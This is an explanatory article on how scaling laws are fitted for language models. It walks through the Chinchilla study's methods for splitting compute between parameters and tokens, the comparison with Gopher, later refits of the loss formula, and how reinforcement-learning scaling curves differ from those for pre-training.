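# Chinchilla compute-optimal scaling and scaling studies of reinforcement learning

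## What do scaling laws measure, and how are language models trained?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from the resources used to train it. For language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, those resources are the size of the model, the amount of text and the amount of computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's prediction error falls along smooth curves as each of the three grows. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used such curves to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text, and applied the result to train a model called Chinchilla. Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they use these formulas to choose its settings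 from smaller, cheaper runs.

Since 2025 researchers have also drawn scaling curves for reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and a program marks its answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of this kind, and its curves flatten towards a ceiling. Understanding why they look so different from the curves for earlier training takes a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

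### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Gopher, the DeepMind model that preceded Chinchilla, has 280 billion parameters. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, today's leading models have more than a trillion.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The number of training tokens, D, includes repeats, so a passage used twice in training counts twice.

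Loss measures how badly the model predicts. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. Researchers average the loss over many tokens. A model that guessed uniformly among the 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% on the right token.

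Compute, C, is the arithmetic that training consumes. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications, or in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour. A short formula links compute to the other two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. According to the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, this takes about twice as many operations, because the program must compute how both the parameters and the inputs to each layer affect the error. That adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

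The formula leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, omits it because it typically takes less than 10% of the total compute. For models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the formula's estimate.

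Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion:

- Gopher: 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (3.0 × 10^11) ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP
- Chinchilla: 6 × (7.0 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on nearly five times as much text, using a similar amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two compute budgets as equal. The 17% gap between them is within the method's margin of error, since DeepMind's own detailed figures for Gopher are 5.76 × 10^23 in one paper and 6.3 × 10^23 in another. An error of that size matters little when the budgets under study differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. The formula's trade-off between model size and text matters more. Once C is fixed, a developer who halves the model can double the text.

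### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

Developers train a language model in stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual stages as pre-training on general text, midtraining on selected text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL). Scaling studies concentrate on pre-training and RL.

In pre-training, the model reads existing text and predicts each next token. The training program compares every prediction with the actual next token, computes the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. A passage of 1,024 tokens therefore provides about a thousand predictions to learn from. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

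RL with checkable answers starts from a pre-trained model, which receives a problem and writes a complete attempt, or rollout, that may include thousands of tokens of reasoning. A program then checks the final answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, a limit the developers later doubled. Over 10,400 steps, its pass rate (the share of its answers that were correct) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

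The update compares attempts at the same question. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The training program subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each successful attempt a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. It then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and the question contributes nothing to the update.

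In RL, the model therefore gets a single mark for a whole attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that a token of pre-training text offers about 3 bits of new information for most of training, whereas a right-or-wrong mark offers at most one bit for an attempt of 10,000 tokens or more. Thinking Machines estimate that RL provides roughly a thousand times less information per token than pre-training. They calculate that the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training carried at most 5.3 million bits. These figures are upper limits on what a model could absorb, and Ord adds that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment seldom is. The argument explains why RL takes so much compute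 per unit of feedback, but it does not predict how far RL can raise a pass rate, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose from 15.6% to 77.9% despite the limited feedback.

RL also takes more compute per token, since the model must generate the text before it can learn from it. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes a forward pass of about 2N FLOPs and learning from it takes the usual 6N, for a total of 8N. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts only the 6N for training, so a study that also counted generation would report more compute for an identical run.

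GPU-hours diverge further from FLOP because chips spend time waiting. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured this for Olmo 3, an open family of models, in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 1.05 million GPU-hours, and the later training specific to its reasoning variant, most of it RL, took about 97,000. During RL, the model's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time while other chips generated them. For this reason, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer FLOP for comparing training stages in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, though GPU-hours are closer to what a developer pays for.

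The division between pretraining and RL is partly a convention. Song and colleagues rewrote RL as a weighted form of next-token prediction and trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, on a mix of ordinary text and RL attempts in one run. This gave better results on reasoning puzzles for the same total compute. Their method still gives every token of ordinary text a weight of one, while the weight on an attempt depends on its score.

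### Why loss and pass rate behave differently

Loss cannot reach zero in practice, because text is not fully predictable. No reader can be sure of the next word after "her favourite colour is". Hoffmann and colleagues include the lowest achievable loss in their formula and estimate it at 1.69. They inferred this value from models whose loss was still above it, and across a wide range of sizes the measured loss keeps falling. Kaplan and colleagues found that each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They saw no departure from the trend at the largest scales they tried, but noted that it "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss".

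Khatri and colleagues measure the pass rate by having the model answer each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times and averaging the results. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so a model at 78% could not keep gaining 8 points each time through three more tenfold increases in compute. The curve may also level off well below 100% if some problems remain unsolvable for a given model and training method.

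The shape of the curve therefore depends on the metric. A model that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy gains only 9 points but makes a tenth as many errors, and the same improvement might produce a much larger gain on harder problems. A curve that flattens near 100% may only mean that the test has become too easy, but flattening at 60% needs another explanation.

### Three curve shapes

Most of the curves in this field take one of three shapes. The numbers below are invented.

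| Compute (units) | Power law: loss | Log-linear law: pass rate | Sigmoidal law: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 20% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 4.00 | 28% | 23.6% |
| 100 | 3.20 | 36% | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.56 | 44% | 56.4% |
| 10,000 | 2.05 | 52% | 59.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.64 | 60% | 60.0% |

Under the power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 0.8. Under the log-linear law, each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points to the pass rate, here 8. Under the sigmoidal law, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve. It starts near 20%, climbs fastest around 100 units of compute, where it has made half of its total gain, and then approaches a ceiling of 60%. The two pass-rate columns start and end at almost the same values, but another tenfold increase in compute would raise the log-linear pass rate to 68% and leave the sigmoidal one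 near 60%.

Shen and colleagues derive the log-linear law as an approximation to the sigmoidal one that holds over a limited range before the curve flattens. Khatri and colleagues point out that far beyond the midpoint of a sigmoidal curve, the distance left to the ceiling approximately follows a power law. In the table, that distance shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.4 and then to 0.04, roughly a factor of ten each time.

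Graphs of these laws nearly always use a logarithmic axis for compute, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. On an ordinary axis, the first five rows of the table would fall in the left tenth of the graph. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the log-linear law is a straight line and the sigmoidal law is an S-shaped curve. The power law becomes a straight line when the loss axis is logarithmic too. Such graphs can make progress seem to need less compute than it does. The log-linear column climbs steadily on the graph, but its first 8 points take 9 units of compute and its last 8 take 90,000.

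### Fitting and extrapolation

To fit a curve, a researcher chooses a shape and then finds the constants that bring it closest to the measurements. Shen and colleagues did this for small models that learned to solve chess puzzles. At intervals during each RL run, they recorded the compute used so far and the pass rate. They chose the log-linear shape, which has two constants, a level and a slope, and fitted it by least squares. This method gives the line with the smallest average squared vertical gap from the measurements. The slope is the number of percentage points the pass rate gains per tenfold increase in compute. Least squares finds a best line for any set of measurements, even ones that follow an S-shaped curve, so a close fit over a short range is weak evidence that the shape is right.

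Extrapolation uses the fitted curve to predict results at more compute than any of the runs used to fit it. Suppose a researcher has measured only the rows for 10, 100 and 1,000 units in the sigmoidal column. Those three points lie exactly on a straight line that rises 16.4 percentage points per tenfold increase, and the line predicts 72.8% at 10,000 units, where the true value is 59.6%. The reliability of a prediction also depends on how far the curve is extended. Khatri and colleagues fitted one curve on the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and checked it by continuing to 100,000, a factor of two. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their fixed-budget comparison runs on at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP and projected to Gopher's budget, about 190 times larger, before training Chinchilla as a test. They warn of "significant uncertainty extrapolating out many orders of magnitude".

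### Splitting a budget and enlarging it

Hoffmann and colleagues asked which number of parameters N and number of training tokens D give the lowest loss L(N, D) for a fixed amount of training compute C. They compared models of different sizes trained with the same compute and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases.

Khatri and colleagues increased the RL compute for a model of fixed size and pre-training, and found that its pass rate followed a sigmoidal curve. The curve holds the parameter count N constant, so its flattening cannot show that a different N would have been better for pre-training. Knowing the best split of pre-training compute between parameters and tokens also doesn't let a forecaster predict how many points the next 10,000 GPU-hours of RL will add to the pass rate.

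## How did Chinchilla find the best split between parameters and training tokens?

Before Chinchilla, developers with more compute mostly built bigger models. Kaplan and colleagues had advised this in 2020, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." They estimated that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens in proportion to C^0.27, where C is training compute. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

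Kaplan and colleagues drew this from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on at most 23 billion tokens of web text. In those runs a larger model reached any given loss after fewer tokens than a smaller one. The most efficient use of compute was therefore to train a large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10% above the level that unlimited training would reach. They estimated that researchers usually trained until the gap was about 2%, and calculated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped at 10%, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

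The largest models of the next two years were consistent with this advice. Hoffmann and colleagues list their parameters and training tokens, and the last column here gives the ratio of the two.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 768 billion | 5.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
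| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Apart from LaMDA, every model before Chinchilla trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever its size.

Kaplan and colleagues also published the constants in their power laws. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, these constants give a model of about 485 billion parameters if the developer also uses the number of tokens per update they recommend, so Gopher was too small by this standard. The relation C ≈ 6ND then leaves about 200 billion training tokens.

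### Four hundred training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues asked the same question with larger models and longer runs. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. The text came from DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. No run used up the whole collection, so training loss was a fair estimate of loss on unseen text.

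The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and developers lower it as training goes on. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered it tenfold over each run and found that the final loss was lowest when the decline ended at about the same time as training. If the planned decline was more than 25% longer than the run, the loss was noticeably worse. The loss partway through a long run is therefore higher than the loss the same model would reach in a run planned to end at that point. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all their models, which is one reason the two studies disagree.

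### The lower envelope of the training curves

The first way of finding the best split uses whole training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a family of models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times with planned lengths that spanned a factor of 16. Each run gives a curve of loss against the compute used so far. They smoothed these curves and interpolated between measurements to get a loss for any amount of compute.

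They then picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. These points form the lower envelope of all the loss curves. Small models have the lowest loss at small budgets, and larger models do as the budget rises. Each point gives a budget, the size of the best model at that budget and the number of tokens it had been trained on. All the points came from the last 15% of their runs, as expected from the finding about learning rates.

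Finally, they fitted two power laws to the points, N* ∝ C^p and D* ∝ C^q, where N* and D* are the best parameter and token counts for a compute budget C. Because C ≈ 6ND, the exponents p and q must add up to 1. The fit gave 0.50 for each. Extended to Gopher's compute budget, the fit gives a model of 67 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

A small experiment tested this result against the older advice. For 10^21 FLOP of training compute, the envelope method gives an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters, and the constants of Kaplan and colleagues give 4.68 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of 2.80 billion parameters and one of 4.74 billion, with the same proportions and learning rates. That much compute is enough to train the smaller model on about 60 billion tokens and the larger on about 35 billion. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

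### IsoFLOP profiles

An isoFLOP profile is a set of runs with the same compute but different model sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues built nine of them, at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, with models of up to 16 billion parameters. At 10^21 FLOP, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on 167 billion tokens, one with 3 billion on 56 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion on 17 billion tokens. Within each profile, the final loss falls to a minimum and then rises as model size increases, because the smallest models lack the capacity to use all their training text and the largest train on too little text for their size.

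To find the bottom of each valley, they fitted a parabola. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, write out the steps. With x standing for the logarithm of N, the researcher fits

L = ux² + vx + w

to the runs at one budget. The lowest point of this curve is at x = −v/(2u), which gives the best size for that budget. Repeating this for nine budgets gives nine best sizes, and on logarithmic axes a straight line through them has the exponent p as its slope. A parabola is a reasonable choice because any smooth valley looks like one close to its bottom. Further out the resemblance fades, and Czech and colleagues found small biases in the estimated sizes when the valley is lopsided.

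The fitted exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens, and the projected optimum for Gopher's compute budget was 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. To estimate the uncertainty, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the exponents 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the data. The middle 80% of the estimates for the parameter exponent p ranged from 0.462 to 0.534, which includes equal growth (0.5) and is far from 0.73.

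They also repeated the isoFLOP analysis on two other datasets, using four compute budgets for each. On C4, a public collection of web text, both exponents were 0.50. On code from GitHub, they were 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens. The near-equal split therefore does not depend on DeepMind's mix of text.

IsoFLOP profiles use only the final loss of each run, so they give fewer data points than the envelope, but each point describes a fully trained model. The method is also easy to copy. Czech and colleagues consider it the most widely adopted of the three, used by laboratories including DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft.

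### A formula for the loss

The remaining method takes the final losses from both sets of runs and fits a single formula to all of them:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the lowest achievable loss. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even after unlimited training. The term b/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The coefficients a and b set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

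Hoffmann and colleagues published these values:

- E = 1.69
- a = 406.4 and α = 0.34
- b = 410.7 and β = 0.28

The exponents are rounded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found the more precise values 0.3392 and 0.2849 in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source file (*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, 2024). With these values, doubling the parameters multiplies the size penalty by 0.79, and doubling the tokens multiplies the data penalty by 0.82.

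The formula assumes that the two penalties add up, so more text helps a small model as much as a large one. Hoffmann and colleagues justify this with theory. The size penalty of a very simple network should shrink as 1/N^0.5, and the best possible rate for this kind of step-by-step training is 1/D^0.5, whatever the size of the model. The fitted exponents are both well below 0.5, so language models improve more slowly than these idealised cases.

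The fitting program adjusts five constants at once to bring the logarithm of the predicted loss close to the logarithm of the measured loss. It measures error with the Huber loss, which squares small misses but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. Because such a program can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, Hoffmann and colleagues started it from every point on a grid of 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how scaling laws are estimated, describes the approach as widely used and restates the same grid.

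At Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the formula predicts that loss falls and then rises as the model gets larger. The table applies the published fit, with its unrounded values, to five ways of dividing that compute between parameters and training tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.165 | 0.082 | 1.940 |
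| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.143 | 1.922 |
| 280 billion | 340 billion | 0.053 | 0.212 | 1.959 |
| 485 billion | 200 billion | 0.044 | 0.248 | 1.986 |

A model of Gopher's size has a data penalty four times as large as its size penalty, so moving compute from parameters to tokens lowers its loss. The predicted loss is nearly flat around its minimum. It changes by less than 0.004 between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters, about a tenth of the difference between 70 billion and 280 billion.

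### Deriving the best split

The best model size for any budget follows from the formula with a little calculus. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer who has chosen N can afford D = C/(6N) tokens. Substituting this for D leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + a/N^α + b × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The lowest loss is where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

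−αa × N^(−α−1) + βb × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N and moving one term across gives

αa/N^α = βb × (6N/C)^β = βb/D^β

Adding 1% to the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.01 × αa/N^α, and adding 1% to the tokens lowers it by about 0.01 × βb/D^β. Either change uses 1% more compute. The condition means that these two reductions are equal at the best split. At any other split, the developer could lower the loss with the same compute by increasing one and reducing the other.

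Collecting the powers of N on one side gives N^(α+β) = (αa/(βb)) × (C/6)^β, and therefore

N* = (αa/(βb))^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (βb/(αa))^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

For Gopher's budget, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. The first factor of N* is 1.30 and the second is 3.1 × 10^10, so their product is about 40 billion parameters, which matches the figure Hoffmann and colleagues report. The rounded exponents give 32 billion instead, so the third decimal place of the exponents matters when the formula is extrapolated this far.

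The exponents on C depend only on α and β. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, whatever the values of a and b, so the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grow as the square root of compute. Four times the compute then calls for twice the parameters and twice the tokens, and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. If β is smaller than α, as in the published fit, the data penalty shrinks more slowly than the parameter penalty, so tokens must grow faster than parameters. The fitted exponents are 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, and the best number of tokens per parameter rises by about 22% with each tenfold increase in compute.

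The results of the three methods, with the older advice for comparison, are these:

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Growth of model and tokens for 10 times the compute | Best model at Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times and 3.2 times | 67 billion |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times and 3.2 times | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times and 3.5 times | 40 billion |
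| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times and 1.9 times | 485 billion |

All three methods put the best model at a quarter of Gopher's size or less, and the formula gave the lowest figure. Hoffmann and colleagues said the formula's figure was lower because the fit gave more weight to the runs that used more compute, where the best size grew more slowly. Besiroglu and colleagues instead traced it to a fitting program that stopped too early.

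### Twenty tokens per parameter

The study's best-known result is the rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, call it the "20-to-1" heuristic and trace it to Hoffmann and colleagues. The number comes from the envelope method, whose projections pair 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens, 10 billion with 205 billion, and 1 trillion with 21.2 trillion. Chinchilla was trained at the same ratio, with 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters.

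The ratio is nearly constant because the two exponents are nearly equal. With the other methods, it rises with model size. Between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the isoFLOP projections go from 20 to 27 tokens per parameter, and the published formula goes from 27 to 94. Equal growth follows from the exponents, but the number 20 also depends on the constants in front of them, which a different dataset could change.

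Putting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², so the best model size is roughly the square root of C/120. For Gopher's budget this gives 69 billion parameters. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens, appeared shortly after Chinchilla and used about five times its compute. For PaLM's budget, the same formula gives 144 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, similarly predicted that 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would have been optimal. PaLM still beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks, as their methods had predicted, because five times the compute outweighs a poor split.

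### Chinchilla against Gopher

These estimates all came from runs far smaller than Gopher, so Hoffmann and colleagues tested them by training one large model. They had estimated that the best size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters, and they chose 70 billion because of data supply and computing efficiency.

Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. These are some of the scores:

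| Test | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TriviaQA (trivia, answered from memory) | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, answered from memory) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
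| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and lost in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Forecasters had expected the best model to average 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla exceeded that more than a year earlier. On BIG-bench, it did worse than Gopher on four of the 62 tasks. The gains were largest on tests of knowledge and reading, and small on the common-sense tests.

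Chinchilla also matched or beat the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, on most of the benchmarks both were tested on. Megatron-Turing NLG used about one and a half times as much training compute, by the 6ND formula.

Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of texts for testing language models. But Chinchilla had trained on over four times as much text, so it was more likely to have already seen some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered this less of a concern.

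Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than the split between parameters and training tokens. It used a newer version of the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. Its vocabulary and mix of text were also slightly different. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, Chinchilla's training setup clearly beat Gopher's at the same size, so some of the gap in the table comes from better training methods. The small experiment at 10^21 FLOP is cleaner evidence for the split, since its two models differed only in size and number of training tokens.

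The test also cannot identify the best model size. It compared models with 70 billion and 280 billion parameters, whose predicted losses differ widely. A 40-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute might have scored about as well as Chinchilla. The formula predicts little change in loss near the best size, so a single large run would probably not have shown which of the two was better.

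### Limits of the study

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate scales. They trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost. Using the envelope method, they projected that a 1-trillion-parameter model would be the best choice at about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, over 200 times Gopher's budget, but they did not test this projection.

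The projections also assume that the best model size follows a straight line against compute on logarithmic axes. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the low-, middle- and high-compute thirds of the envelope, the best size grew more slowly at higher compute. They left this curvature out of their estimates and noted that they might be overestimating the best size for large models. If so, the right ratio at the largest compute budgets would be above 20 tokens per parameter.

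The analysis also did not measure the value of repeated text. Every run used less than one full pass through the data, so the data penalty b/D^β describes only the value of text the model has not seen before. Chinchilla itself was trained slightly outside these conditions, with 1.24 passes through DeepMind's main web collection and 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, which made up only 1% of its 1.4 trillion training tokens. Larger models need much more text under the rule. By the envelope method, a model of Gopher's size would need about 5.9 trillion tokens, nearly 20 times what Gopher used. Hoffmann and colleagues also expected larger datasets to help only if their quality was high.

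The study minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Chinchilla needs less compute to run than Gopher because it has a quarter of the parameters, but this was a by-product. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget, and that developers who want a model that needs little compute to run deliberately train a smaller one on far more text.

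## Has the Chinchilla result survived re-analysis?

The main finding, that parameters (N) and training tokens (D) should grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases, has held up. Later estimates of the exponent for parameters mostly fall between 0.49 and 0.58, where 0.50 means equal growth. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73. The published coefficients of the loss formula L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β needed correction because the fitting program stopped too early. The corrected values more than double the optimal model size at 10^26 FLOP.

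### Rebuilding the data and refitting the formula

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered data on the Chinchilla runs from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot is one run, with its position showing the model size and compute and its colour showing the loss. They used a program to extract these values from the graphics file. The recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01 because the colour scale has just 256 shades. The model-size axis has no tick marks, so they estimated its values from the positions of the labels.

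This produced 245 runs. The researchers set five aside because those runs had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. They fitted the remaining 240 with the original method.

| Constant | Published, full precision | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| a | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
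| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| b | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for parameters, β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The coefficient b is five times larger in the refit, yet the two formulas predict nearly the same loss within the range of the experiments. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, the published constants predict a loss of 2.478 and the refit predicts 2.481. A larger b increases the data penalty, a larger β makes it shrink faster, and a higher floor E offsets the remaining difference. The predictions diverge only at much more compute than the experiments used.

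Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original Chinchilla scaling law fits poorly mostly because its published exponents were rounded. Using 0.28 for the data exponent β instead of 0.2849 makes the data term in the predicted loss about 13% too large at 100 billion training tokens. The full-precision values fit better, but still significantly worse than their new estimates.

The remaining misfit came from the fitting program, which stops once further steps barely change the number it is minimising. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made this number hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the best fit. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla paper, confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared.

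The same fault made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula to random samples of the runs, but the program stopped early each time, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values. As a result, the reported interval for the parameter exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. The refit has a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing the refit's interval 50 times would take 2,500 times its 240 runs, or 600,000. The original study probably had fewer than 500.

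### What the correction changes at 10^26 FLOP

The previous section derived the best model size for a compute budget C:

N* = (αa/(βb))^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

For C = 10^26 FLOP, C/6 is 1.67 × 10^25.

- Published constants: 1.178^1.602 × (1.67 × 10^25)^0.4565 = 1.30 × (3.26 × 10^11) ≈ 424 billion parameters
- Refitted constants: 0.220^1.401 × (1.67 × 10^25)^0.5126 = 0.120 × (8.49 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 trillion parameters

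The table adds the training tokens, D = C/(6N), and includes Gopher's budget for comparison.

| Budget | Constants | Best model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | Published, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | Published, full precision | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
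| 10^26 FLOP | Published, rounded | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 153 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Published, full precision | 424 billion | 39 trillion | 93 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Refit | 1.02 trillion | 16 trillion | 16 |

At Gopher's budget, the optimal model size under the refit is almost exactly that of Chinchilla, in line with the lower envelope and the isoFLOP profiles. The three original methods therefore disagreed mostly because of the fitting program. Under the refit, the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls by only about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas it rises with the published constants.

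Choosing the wrong model size raises the loss less than these figures suggest, because the loss changes slowly near its minimum. If the refit is right, a developer who followed the published constants at 10^26 FLOP would get a loss only 0.003 above the lowest possible with that compute. The best split between model size and training data would reach the same loss with about 23% less compute, which would save a lot of money at this scale. The published formula and the refit differ more in the losses they predict. At its best split, the published formula predicts a loss of 1.795, which is below 1.817, the lowest loss possible under the refit with any amount of compute.

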